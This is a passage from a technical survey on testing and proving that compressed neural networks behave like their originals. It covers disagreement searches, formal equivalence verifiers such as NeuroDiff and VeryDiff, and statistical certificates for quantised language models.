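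The plain disagreement rate is easier to interpret. The same student disagreed with its teacher on 36% of functions, although its accuracy was only 1.5 points lower. Because there are two possible answers, every disagreement is a flip. Two models with these accuracies would disagree on about 48% of functions if their errors were independent, and the student's 36% is closer to that than to the 0% of a perfect copy.

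The other headline figure, a "285% greater performance drop", comes from a separate experiment that altered the programs. Three attack methods renamed variables and functions to try to make each model change answers it had got right. Awal and colleagues don't show how they calculated 285%. The closest match in their results is an attack on CodeBERT's judgements of equivalent code, which succeeded on 16.9% of the teacher's correct answers and 48.6% of an AVATAR student's. The student's rate is 2.9 times the teacher's, or 188% higher.

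Student models were more vulnerable than their teachers in 20 of the 24 published comparisons, although some differences were small. Each attack used the model's own predictions to guide the renaming, so these rates apply to deliberate attacks, not to ordinary renaming by programmers.

### Unnatural inputs, frequency and failed searches

A search that rewards disagreement can drift towards inputs that no user would send. Validity checks reduce this problem but don't remove it, and raters still judged 9% to 29% of DiffGAN's images invalid after filtering. In text, a replacement word may change the meaning enough to justify a different answer, so *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) adds a check that the meaning stays the same. Renaming variables in code avoids this difficulty, but the studies of code models covered few tasks and programming languages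 and had no standard measures, according to *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of 45 papers.

The number of disagreements a search finds is a poor guide to how often users will encounter one. One pair of digit classifiers disagreed on 82 of 10,000 ordinary test images, or 0.8%. DiffGAN generated about 5,000 disagreements for the same pair in an hour and more than 10,000 in three hours. Estimating how common disagreements are requires a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. The sample should reflect real conditions such as image distortion, which Hu, Xie and colleagues found raised the disagreement rate between originals and quantised copies by up to 5.28 percentage points.

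A search that finds nothing is also only weak evidence that the two models agree. On one Llama-2 model, random search, the general-purpose testing program and the genetic algorithm failed on all 50 of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' prompts, while their guided search succeeded on 68%.

For language models, a disagreement may also come from variation between runs of the same model rather than from compression. Running each model several times on the saved input would help separate a stable difference from an intermittent one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues checked for this variation by loading two copies of a model at the same precision, and the copies gave identical outputs.

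Developers can use the saved inputs as regression tests, but training on them may not reduce the number of disagreements. When Hu, Xie and colleagues retrained original models on inputs that had caused disagreements, then quantised the retrained models, new disagreements appeared and the total did not fall.

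## Proving that two networks agree on every input

A search can miss a disagreement between two networks. Formal verification can determine whether they disagree anywhere in a stated region of inputs, even one that contains infinitely many. A program called a verifier analyses the whole region at once and returns a proof that the networks agree, an input on which they disagree, or no answer if it runs out of time.

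Most equivalence proofs concern small networks whose layers alternate between computing weighted sums and applying the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

### Two properties to prove

A proof can establish two of the standards of sameness described earlier. For an original network f, a compressed network f′ and a region of inputs X, ε-equivalence means

‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

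where the double bars usually stand for the largest difference on any single output. Top-1 equivalence means

argmaxᵢ f(x)ᵢ = argmaxᵢ f′(x)ᵢ for every x in X

where argmax picks the output with the highest score. Neither property implies the other, because a tiny change can reverse a near-tie and a large one can leave the top answer in place.

If two language models' logits never differed by more than ε, the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities could never exceed 2ε. The logarithm of each probability is a logit minus a term shared by all tokens, and each of these could differ between the models by at most ε. This limit would hold for every text in X, whereas a measured KL divergence covers only a sample of text.

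The region X is often a small box around a known input. For example, if each pixel in a 784-pixel image can change by up to 3 grey levels in either direction, the box contains up to 7⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 663 digits. Tests could try only a tiny share of them. A proof covers them all, but it doesn't apply to images outside the box or show that the original's answers are correct.

### Why proofs can take so long

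Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) that deciding ε-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Finding a counterexample is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, because checking one only requires running both networks on it and comparing the outputs. The opposite problem, proving that no counterexample exists, is in coNP. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in its class.

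Their proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete, which asks whether a network N has any input that satisfies a list of linear constraints on its input and output. They build a second network that computes N's output plus an extra amount

d = max(0, 2ε − m)

where additional ReLU neurons compute m so that it exceeds ε exactly when an input violates some constraint. If an input satisfies all the constraints, d is at least ε, and the two networks are not ε-equivalent there. Otherwise, d is less than ε. A fast way to check equivalence would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

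Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete. So no method can be fast on every pair of networks unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each one is either off (its output is zero) or on (it passes its input through), and once every ReLU's state is fixed, the whole network is a linear function that is easy to analyse. Two networks with 300 ReLUs each have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of on and off between them, which is more than 10¹⁸⁰. Most of these never occur. In a small region of inputs, many ReLUs stay on or off throughout, and the verifier only has to consider both states for the rest, so the size of the region can matter as much as the size of the networks.

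### Writing both networks as constraints

One approach hands the problem to a general-purpose solver. The weighted sums are already linear equations. For a ReLU with input x and output y, where x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, a standard encoding adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ x − l × (1 − a)

If a is 1, these constraints force y to equal x, and if a is 0, they force y to be 0. The solver receives both networks with the same input and searches for the largest difference between their outputs. If that difference is below ε, the networks are ε-equivalent in that region.

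Consider two tiny networks on the interval from −1 to 1:

f(x) = 2 × ReLU(1.03x)

f′(x) = 2 × ReLU(x)

The second network is a copy of the first with the weight 1.03 rounded to 1. Both output 0 for negative x. For positive x, their outputs differ by 0.06x, so a solver would find a largest difference of 0.06, at x = 1.

This method works for networks of different shapes because the solver does not need to match one network's neurons with the other's. MILPEquiv, a 2020 program by Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz, uses it and can also find the largest region around an input in which the two networks are equivalent. It worked well on small cases, such as two digit classifiers with 64-pixel inputs and 84 ReLUs between them.

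### Tracing sets of inputs through both networks

Geometric path enumeration uses the fact that the networks are linear in pieces. It describes a set of inputs as

x = c + G × α

where c is a centre, G a matrix of directions, and α a list of numbers limited by linear constraints. A layer of weighted sums turns one such set exactly into another. When a set reaches a ReLU that is on for some of its members and off for others, the program splits the set in two and continues with each half.

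In the example, the set starts as x = α, with α between −1 and 1. The ReLU in f splits it at zero. The negative half produces an output of 0, and the positive half produces 2.06α. The program then sends each half of the input through f′, which gives 0 and 2α. Both networks' outputs are expressed in the same α, so the program can subtract them and gets differences of 0 and 0.06α.

In 2021, Teuber and colleagues extended this method from one network to two in a program called NNEquiv. They tested it on nine pairs of networks, using regions chosen to be hard for the program's basic version. Four pairs came from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. The second network in each pair was either retrained or a smaller student. The other five pairs classified handwritten digits.

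Splitting at every ReLU took 54,390 seconds for the nine pairs. The final version of NNEquiv starts with a looser outline of the set and splits only when the outline is too loose to prove the property, which cut the total to 1,553 seconds. It proved the collision-avoidance pairs ε-equivalent for ε = 0.05 in 85 to 327 seconds each. MILPEquiv reached its three-hour limit on three of those four pairs, but was faster than NNEquiv on four of the five digit pairs. The researchers suspect that NNEquiv is less effective on the digit networks because they have 64 inputs, while the collision-avoidance networks have 5.

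NNEquiv was much better at finding disagreements. Given two minutes for each of 900 regions known to contain a counterexample, it found counterexamples in 890 regions, while the better version of MILPEquiv found them in 315.

### Carrying the difference through the layers

A faster but less exact method computes an upper and a lower limit for each neuron, without splitting every set. Computing these limits separately for the two example networks loses too much information. On the interval from −1 to 1, f lies between 0 and 2.06, and f′ lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges allows f − f′ to be anywhere from −2 to 2.06, but the extremes could occur only if f and f′ received different inputs.

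Differential verification tracks the difference itself. If a and a′ are the values of matching neurons, and w and w′ the weights on their outgoing connections, then

w × a − w′ × a′ = w × (a − a′) + (w − w′) × a′

The first term carries forward the difference that has already built up, and the second adds the part caused by rounding this weight. For the two example networks, the calculation is:

1. Both networks receive the same x, so the initial difference is 0.
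2. The first weights differ by 0.03, so the difference before the ReLU is 0.03x, which lies between −0.03 and 0.03.
3. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the difference after it also lies between −0.03 and 0.03.
4. The last weight is 2 in both networks, so the final difference lies between −0.06 and 0.06.

This is enough to certify ε = 0.1, although the true range is 0 to 0.06. The lower limit of −0.06 comes from the negative inputs, where the ReLUs remove the difference. If the result were too loose, the verifier could get the exact range by splitting the input interval at zero. With separate limits for each network, it would need more than 30 pieces between 0 and 1 to certify the same ε.

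The 2020 program ReluDiff introduced this method. When a ReLU might be on or off, ReluDiff replaces an expression such as 0.03x with the fixed limits −0.03 and 0.03, which loses the link between each input and the difference it produces. Its successor, *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020), uses sloping limits. In the example, they put the final difference between 0.03x − 0.03 and 0.03x + 0.03. The extremes are still −0.06 and 0.06, but the gap between the limits at any particular x is 0.06 instead of 0.12. NeuroDiff also represents some uncertain differences with their own variables, so that later layers can cancel them when they appear twice.

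The paper compares the methods on an invented network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, after rounding all its weights to whole numbers:

| Method | Limits on the difference |
|---|---|
| Each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping limits only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, full method | −1.65 to 1.18 |

The main experiments used 49 networks and copies with their weights reduced from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. Each proof had a 30-minute limit. For the collision-avoidance networks, whose scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, NeuroDiff proved all 143 tasks at ε = 0.05, and an upgraded version of ReluDiff proved 141. At ε = 0.01, NeuroDiff proved 138 and the upgraded ReluDiff proved 91.

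The largest network in the experiments classifies handwritten digits and has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 4 million weights. Paulsen and Wang took 100 images and allowed some randomly chosen pixels to take any value. With 21 such pixels, NeuroDiff proved ε-equivalence at ε = 1 for all 100 images, and the upgraded ReluDiff for 30. With 27 pixels, the totals were 83 and 0. When every pixel could change a little, NeuroDiff could handle changes of up to 6 grey levels out of 255. Its limits loosen quickly as the box grows. Before any splitting, its average upper limit on the difference between the networks' outputs rose from 0.20 for changes of 3 levels to 1.30 for changes of 8.

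VeryDiff, from Teuber and colleagues' 2024 paper, combines differential verification with sets like those in NNEquiv. The table shows how many regions each program proved ε-equivalent for original and pruned networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Marabou are general verifiers for single networks, but they can handle a pair if the two are first joined into one network.

| Program | Collision avoidance | Digits |
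|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 352 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 121 | 175 |
| Marabou | 110 | 10 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 0 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | not reported |

Alpha-beta-CROWN found 110 counterexamples for the digit networks, compared with VeryDiff's 62, probably because it attacks the network directly before attempting a proof. The better program to start with may therefore depend on whether the user expects the two networks to agree.

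### Why the top answer is harder

Tracking differences did not help VeryDiff prove top-1 equivalence and even slowed it down. Suppose the original scores answer A above answer B, and compression is known to change A's lead by at most 0.06 in either direction. If A's lead in the original is only known to be at least 0, its lead in the copy could be as low as −0.06, so the copy might score B higher. The limit would rule this out only if A's lead in the original were known to exceed 0.06.

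Top-1 equivalence also tends to be false over a large region. If the original's answer changes from A to B within the region, the two are tied at some inputs, and the copy would have to switch at exactly the same points. Pruning or rounding almost always moves these points slightly. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring agreement only where the original is confident, which makes proofs over larger regions possible.

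### Letting counterexamples choose the number of bits

A verifier can also guide compression. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) alternates between two programs. One searches for the smallest number of bits for each layer that keeps the original network's top answer on a list of inputs. The other tries to prove that the compressed network gives the same top answer as the original over whole regions of inputs. If the second program finds a counterexample, CEG4N adds that input to the list and searches again.

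For example, rounding the earlier invented model's weights to 4 bits changed its answer from A to B when all four inputs were 1. Once that input is on the list, the search would have to reject 4 bits. It could then propose 5 bits, since A scores 0.56 and B about 0.51 on that input, and the verifier would check the rest of the region.

Matos and colleagues tested CEG4N on five collision-avoidance networks and several much smaller classifiers. In the published table, 12 of 14 runs finished and two timed out (four, according to the paper's text). The collision-avoidance networks needed 5 to 14 bits per layer, and the smaller ones needed 2 to 4. Those runs took minutes. The digit networks, which had at most 35 ReLUs, took hours. Both timeouts in the table occurred when all 784 pixels could vary, while in the successful digit runs at most 10 pixels could vary.

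Every successful run finished in its first round, so the verifier never returned a counterexample. The experiments show that CEG4N can certify a quantised network, but not whether counterexamples improve its choice of bit widths.

A proof may cover only a small part of the input space. A certified copy of a small network for classifying iris flowers had an accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 93.3% for the original. The proof covered only regions around one example of each species, and the copy's new mistakes were outside those regions.

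### Pruning and repairing with a verifier

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, use a verifier to decide which neurons to delete. If it proves that a ReLU is always off or always on for the inputs in question, the ReLU is unnecessary, and merging its calculation into the next layer leaves every output unchanged. They also delete some ReLUs that switch between on and off, by putting a straight line in their place. For an input between l and u, the best line is wrong by at most

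−l × u / (2 × (u − l))

With l = −0.1 and u = 1, the error is at most 0.045. It shrinks towards zero as l does, so removing a ReLU that is almost always on adds little error. But the error can grow in later layers, so the verifier still has to check its effect on the network's output.

This method made collision-avoidance networks up to 71% smaller while keeping their outputs within a set tolerance. An earlier method that removed only neurons that always output zero achieved reductions of up to 10%. Lahav and Katz also divide the input region into parts and make a separate network for each. Within a smaller part, more ReLUs are always on or always off, so each network can be smaller still.

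If a copy fails the check, more training may repair it. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, join the original and the copy into one network whose output is the difference between them. A verifier computes the largest difference δ for each output over a region. They then retrain the copy towards

target = copy's output + δ / α

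where α controls the size of the correction. They repeat the process until the difference is small enough or ten rounds have passed.

The paper's digit classifier had 218,058 weights and biases. Quantisation shrank its file from 855 to 226 KB and lowered its accuracy from 98% to 91%. Repair restored accuracy to 98%. For ten randomly chosen images, it also reduced the average largest difference between the two networks from between 0.42 and 0.83 to between 0.06 and 0.15. The paper does not compare this repair with ordinary retraining, which might have recovered much of the accuracy without a verifier. Unlike retraining, the verifier gives a measured limit on the remaining difference, though only for inputs near the ten images.

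### When the layers do not match

Differential verification requires matching neurons in one network to their counterparts in the other. Rounding doesn't change the network's structure, so the match is obvious. Pruned networks can be harder to match, and Li and colleagues object that existing differential tools don't support compression that changes the structure. Two partial remedies are to treat a deleted neuron as one whose weights are all zero, as NeuroDiff can, and to replace a missing layer with one that passes its input through unchanged, as Mo and colleagues do.

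Filling gaps lets the program run but doesn't make the weights similar. ReluDiff quickly verified copies whose weights differed from the original's by 0.00009 on average. On retrained networks with the same structure but an average difference of 0.48, it was slower than NNEquiv and timed out when ε was small. A distilled student's weights are likely to differ at least as much, since its tenth neuron has no particular relation to its teacher's tenth neuron. Solver encodings and geometric path enumeration can still compare the two, but they don't use the shortcut that makes larger networks manageable.

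Rounding also makes it easier to reuse a proof. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a method that proves a property of the original network and then tries the same steps on the compressed one. More of the steps carried over to quantised networks than to pruned ones, which suggests that rounding rarely switches a ReLU on or off. The method was still slow because it relied on a conventional solver.

### Exact proofs and inexact hardware

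Many of these proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds as it calculates. If rounding changes each network's output by at most η, a proved limit of ε on their difference becomes ε + 2η in practice. In the example with a limit of 0.06, the claim that the networks differ by less than 0.1 would still hold if η were below 0.02. Finding η is difficult because it varies with the hardware and software.

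The verifier makes rounding errors too. During work on NNEquiv, a solver returned very different maximum values for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before. The researchers switched to 64-bit numbers and had an exact solver check any case before ruling that case out.

PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, computes bounds that allow for floating-point rounding. CEG4N translates both networks into C programs and checks those, including their 64-bit arithmetic. Its proofs therefore apply to the C programs, but the networks may run on different software. CEG4N also rounds only the weights and biases, so its proofs don't cover copies that round activations too.

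### The size of networks in current competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares the leading verifiers every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven verifiers on 25 sets of problems. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

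A typical problem asks whether small changes to one image can alter a single network's answer. A set of problems may take at most six hours in total, for example 100 problems with 3.6 minutes each, on a machine with at most one graphics chip. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong result loses 150. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce the counterexample, because the organisers can check it. They run the network on that input themselves, since some programs reported outputs that differed from those of the standard software.

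One set of problems in the competition uses VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. VGG-16 is far larger than the networks in the equivalence studies, but the problems don't compare it with a second network, and its inclusion doesn't mean that the verifiers can prove much about it.

The 4-million-weight digit classifier is a better reference point for equivalence. A small modern language model with 8 billion weights is 2,000 times larger, and GPT-3 is more than 40,000 times larger. NeuroDiff also tested only mild compression, from 32-bit weights to 16-bit ones, and for a language model the 16-bit version is usually the original. Compressing that original to 4 bits changes it far more, which would loosen every limit the verifier computes.

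### Attention and generated text

Besides size, attention also makes networks hard to verify. It multiplies activations by one another and then applies softmax, so fixing which neurons are on or off no longer makes the network linear. Verifiers can replace these operations with linear bounds, but the bounds become looser with each layer. Alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT both accept transformers, the attention-based networks behind today's language models, but proving something useful about a transformer is much harder than loading it into a verifier.

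Recent research deals with small models or single operations. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs through up to four layers of an artificial transformer, and tests pruning on a model with 1,218 weights. It also cites work by Ladner and others in which one method that traces sets of inputs was impractical for BERT, a 2018 language model with at least 110 million weights. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) gives a way to compute exact limits for the softmax step alone. According to the same paper, earlier exact proofs for transformers used a variant of attention without ordinary softmax.

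It is also unclear what region of inputs a proof about text should cover, since words, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts. A verifier could allow small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model, but most points in that region would correspond to no token, and a harmless rewording could lie outside it. Listing every possible text doesn't work either, because the 248,320-token vocabulary of the Qwen model mentioned earlier allows nearly 10⁵⁴ texts of ten tokens.

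Agreement is much harder to prove for whole replies than for a single next token. For one prompt with greedy decoding, running both models shows whether they write the same text on that set-up, so no proof is needed. For a set of prompts, the verifier has to prove that both models choose the same next token for each prompt, then add the chosen tokens and repeat the proof on the longer texts. The set splits wherever different prompts lead to different tokens, and a long reply can require thousands of these steps.

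*Vertex-Softmax* notes that at this scale researchers turn to other kinds of guarantee, such as statistical statements about a distribution of prompts or rules that a program enforces while the model runs. Even in the 2025 competition, one entrant, NNV from Vanderbilt University, included a statistical method for networks too large for its exact methods.

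## Guarantees that cover most inputs

A single counterexample, however rare, refutes the claim that two networks agree on every input. Li and colleagues imagine two compressed networks, one that differs from its original by more than ε on 0.5% of inputs and another that does so on 10%. Both fail ε-equivalence, although most developers would much prefer the first. A developer can instead require agreement only where the original is confident, or only on a stated share of inputs.

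### Agreement where the original is confident

Teuber and colleagues call their version of the first requirement δ-top-1 equivalence. The copy must give the same top answer as the original, with any level of confidence, on every input in the region where the original's top probability is at least δ, a threshold of 0.5 or more.

A verifier can check this without computing softmax exactly. If answer A has a probability of at least δ, every other answer B has at most 1 − δ, so the logits must satisfy

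z(A) − z(B) ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

At δ = 0.9, A leads by at least 2.20. If compression changes that lead by at most 0.06, A still leads by at least 2.14 in the copy. Differential verification is useful here because of this minimum lead, though it was not useful for plain top-1 equivalence.

The condition on logits is exact when there are two possible answers. With five possible answers, it also admits some inputs on which the original model's confidence is as low as 0.69, so the verifier may have to rule out false counterexamples.

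VeryDiff represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a list of directions, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. In two dimensions, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) gives the example of a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. In zonotope form, the inputs are x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5b, with a and b between −1 and 1.

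1. The first sum is 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b. It is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing.
2. The second is 0.5a − 0.5b, which can have either sign. The verifier replaces its ReLU with 0.25 + 0.25a − 0.25b + 0.25c, where c is a new number between −1 and 1 that covers the approximation error.
3. The output is 1.25 + 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.25c, which lies between 0 and 2.5.

The true range is 0 to 2. The paper itself gets 0 to 3 because it uses a wider error term.

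VeryDiff computes one zonotope for the original, one for the copy and one for their difference. All three share the same a and b because both networks receive the same input. A solver then looks for the largest lead that any other answer could have over A in the copy, given A's minimum lead in the original. If no other answer can overtake A, and the same holds for every possible top answer, the proof is complete. Otherwise, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and tries again.

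### How much of the input space these proofs cover

Teuber and colleagues tested the property on small networks that sort particle collisions at CERN into five classes. Each network had 16 inputs and between 40 and 160 ReLUs. They made 40 copies by pruning 10% to 50% of the ReLUs and training the networks a little further. The input regions were boxes of up to 3 standard deviations on every input. If the inputs were independent and normally distributed, a box reaching 3 standard deviations either side of the average would contain about 96% of them, far more than a small box around one image.

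Checking each of the 40 copies at five box sizes and eight confidence thresholds gave 1,600 claims. VeryDiff proved 77 of them and found counterexamples to 1,427. Many of the counterexamples reflect real damage, since 17 of the copies had lost at least 18 points of accuracy. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 18 claims. VeryDiff was typically about 320 times faster on the claims that both programs proved.

Tracking the difference helped most at moderate thresholds. For one lightly pruned network, VeryDiff proved agreement at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. A version that did not track the difference had covered only 19% of the input space when it reached its ten-minute limit. Some proofs used a threshold of 99.99999%, which leaves few inputs to cover.

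Results were better on networks that use seven measurements to tell two varieties of rice apart. VeryDiff proved 236 of 640 claims about pruned copies and 347 of 1,152 about copies that were also retrained.

These guarantees apply only when the original's confidence reaches a threshold. If it never does, any copy passes, however often the two disagree. Athavale and colleagues propose a looser rule for a related problem, whether small changes to an input alter one network's answer. Their rule counts a change only if the network is confident in both answers. Applied to compressed models, it would not count a failure when a copy replaced a confident right answer with a low-confidence wrong one. That may be acceptable if a person reviews every low-confidence answer.

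The program handles networks with one layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, while the previous best method handled 15 ReLUs. Proofs that cover most of the input space are therefore still limited to very small networks.

### SimCert and a stated share of inputs

SimCert, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, tries to prove that two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of an input region. It measures the share by volume, which treats all inputs in the region as equally likely. The paper calls this share a confidence level, although SimCert calculates it without testing a sample.

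The program tracks the difference between the networks from layer to layer, as NeuroDiff does. For a pruned network, it treats each deleted neuron as still present but with an output of zero, so every neuron in one network still has a counterpart in the other. The difference at that neuron is the original neuron's output. If that output is between 0 and 0.1 and the outgoing weight is 2, the deletion adds between 0 and 0.2 to the difference in the next layer. This method assumes that pruning left the other weights unchanged, so it doesn't apply to a network retrained after pruning.

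The result is a pair of linear limits, L(x) and U(x), with the difference always between them. The networks agree to within ε wherever U(x) ≤ ε and L(x) ≥ −ε, so

P(agreement) ≥ 1 − P(U > ε) − P(L < −ε)

In the paper's example, x is uniform between −1 and 1, L(x) = 0.09x − 0.45, U(x) = 0.03x + 0.40, and ε = 0.5. Earlier methods limit the two probabilities with Hoeffding's inequality, which says that a quantity with a range of width R exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most

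exp(−2t² / R²)

SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes account of the variance σ² and the largest distance M from the average:

exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

U averages 0.40 and must rise by 0.10 to cross the tolerance, while L averages −0.45 and must fall by only 0.05. The table compares the two inequalities with a direct calculation from the same lines.

| | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Direct calculation |
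|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that U exceeds 0.5 | at most 0.004 | at most 0.021 | 0 |
| Chance that L is below −0.5 | at most 0.857 | at most 0.743 | 0.222 |
| Guaranteed agreement | 0.139 | 0.236 | 0.778 |

U never exceeds 0.43, and L is below −0.5 only when x is less than −0.556, which happens 22.2% of the time. Both inequalities are therefore very loose here. The probability could be even higher than 0.778, because the true difference may stay well above L. With many inputs, the direct calculation is harder, but a program could still estimate the probability closely by evaluating L and U at random points.

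Li and colleagues compared SimCert with PROVEN, an earlier method for single networks, which they adapted by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference between two networks' outputs. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, SimCert usually gave a narrower range for the share of inputs on which the two networks agree, most consistently at the smallest tolerance, ε = 0.01.

One test on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, let 15 pixels vary and measured how far each could change while the original and compressed networks still agreed on 99.99% of inputs. For a three-layer network, the limit rose from about 5 grey levels out of 255 with PROVEN to 8 with SimCert. For a four-layer network, it rose from 3 to 4.

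The largest test used a network with roughly 20 million weights that classifies images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In each image, 30 randomly chosen pixels could vary. The table shows the largest change to each of these pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, that each method could certify.

| Neurons pruned | Tolerance ε | NeuroDiff, all inputs | PROVEN, 99.99% of inputs | SimCert, 99.99% of inputs |
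|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

SimCert could certify changes 9% to 20% larger than a proof for all inputs could, by excluding 0.01% of inputs from its guarantee. The tolerance rises with the amount of pruning, so the rows don't show how pruning alone affects the result. The calculation also assumes that pixels vary independently, but neighbouring pixels in real photographs don't. SimCert supports only simple feed-forward networks, and Li and colleagues leave transformers and distilled students to future work.

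### A guarantee from random samples

A much simpler guarantee works for models of any size and requires only running both of them. Suppose they disagree on a share r of inputs. The chance that n independent random inputs show no disagreement is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 random inputs show no disagreement, the disagreement rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Drug researchers use this "rule of 3" to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites an early warning by Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

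Quantised language models often change more than 1% of their answers, so a sample of 3,000 will almost always contain some disagreements. The sample still gives an upper limit on the disagreement rate, about 0.16% after one disagreement and 1.4% after 30. This method counts every disagreement, which a test of score equivalence does not.

The guarantee holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. If all 3,000 inputs are English questions, it doesn't cover Malayalam, long documents or harmful requests. Even a sample of real traffic can miss a small group of users. If a group sends 0.05% of the traffic, a copy could fail on every request from that group and still have an overall disagreement rate below 0.1%. A separate guarantee for the group would need 3,000 requests from that group.

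A low disagreement rate can also mean many disagreements. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that when a model is used at large scale, improbable outputs can become certain to occur eventually. At a million requests a day, a disagreement rate of 0.1% means 1,000 disagreements a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million inputs with no disagreements.

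### Certifying language models statistically

Most recent statistical certificates for language models concern one system at a time. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. A Lumos program draws independent prompts, counts the acceptable replies, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact version of the sampling limit that works for any count. With 95% confidence, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under one adversarial distribution. Earlier certificates of this kind cover fairness, reading comprehension, harmful conversations and tool choice.

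Sampling is less informative about rare harms. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), sampling typically gives a lower limit of zero for the chance of a harmful output. The paper's method steers generation towards harmful outputs to find a rigorous lower limit above zero.

A certificate for the original model doesn't automatically carry over to a quantised copy. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives guarantees for models that judge another model's replies. These guarantees require the judged model's weights, decoding method and hidden instructions to stay the same after certification.

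*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that lets a model decline questions when it is uncertain, and recalibrates it at each precision. The risk of error stayed below the 10% target for three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, although accuracy fell by 2.8 to 3.7 points between 16 and 4 bits.

The same calculations can certify a pair of models if "success" means that both give equivalent answers. For open-ended replies, a person or a program has to judge equivalence. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to allow for an imperfect judge when certifying a single model, but any bias in the human labels used for calibration carries over into the certificate.

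Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, do compare a quantised model with a reference model. For each text, they measure how much worse the copy predicts it, counting improvements as zero and scaling the result to lie between 0 and 1. If n random texts show no damage at all, their formula limits the average damage, with 95% confidence, to about

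(K + 3) / n

K accounts for choosing a copy after seeing the results. It is zero for a copy chosen in advance, which gives the 3/n rule again. For the best of 20 copies given equal weight beforehand, K is ln 20, or about 3, so the same guarantee needs twice as many texts. Copies that behave identically combine their weight, which lowers K. This measure of damage has been used to choose bit widths and scales for GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

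Their experiments on newer models certify a narrower claim. In OLMoE-1B-7B, they selected 27,550 weights in the output head, the last layer, which computes the logits. The certificate covers reversing the signs of any combination of these weights. Testing every combination would be impossible, so for each text they calculate the most that the changes together could reduce the top token's lead. If the lead is larger than this, no combination can change the prediction.

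With an 8-bit KV cache, this check failed on 4 of 8,192 random texts, which puts an upper limit of 0.217% on the failure rate. Taken alone, this result would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.11%, but the published figure is higher because it is one of several limits that must all hold at once. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the limits were 0.121% with an 8-bit cache and 0.292% when the value part of the cache used only 4 bits.

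These percentages compare each quantised model with its edited version, not with the 16-bit original. In a separate test on GPT-2, Eamaz and Soltanalian found that predictions matched those made with a 16-bit cache 99.2% of the time when using an 8-bit cache and 84.4% of the time when using a 4-bit cache. The certificates for edited weights do not cover these larger changes.

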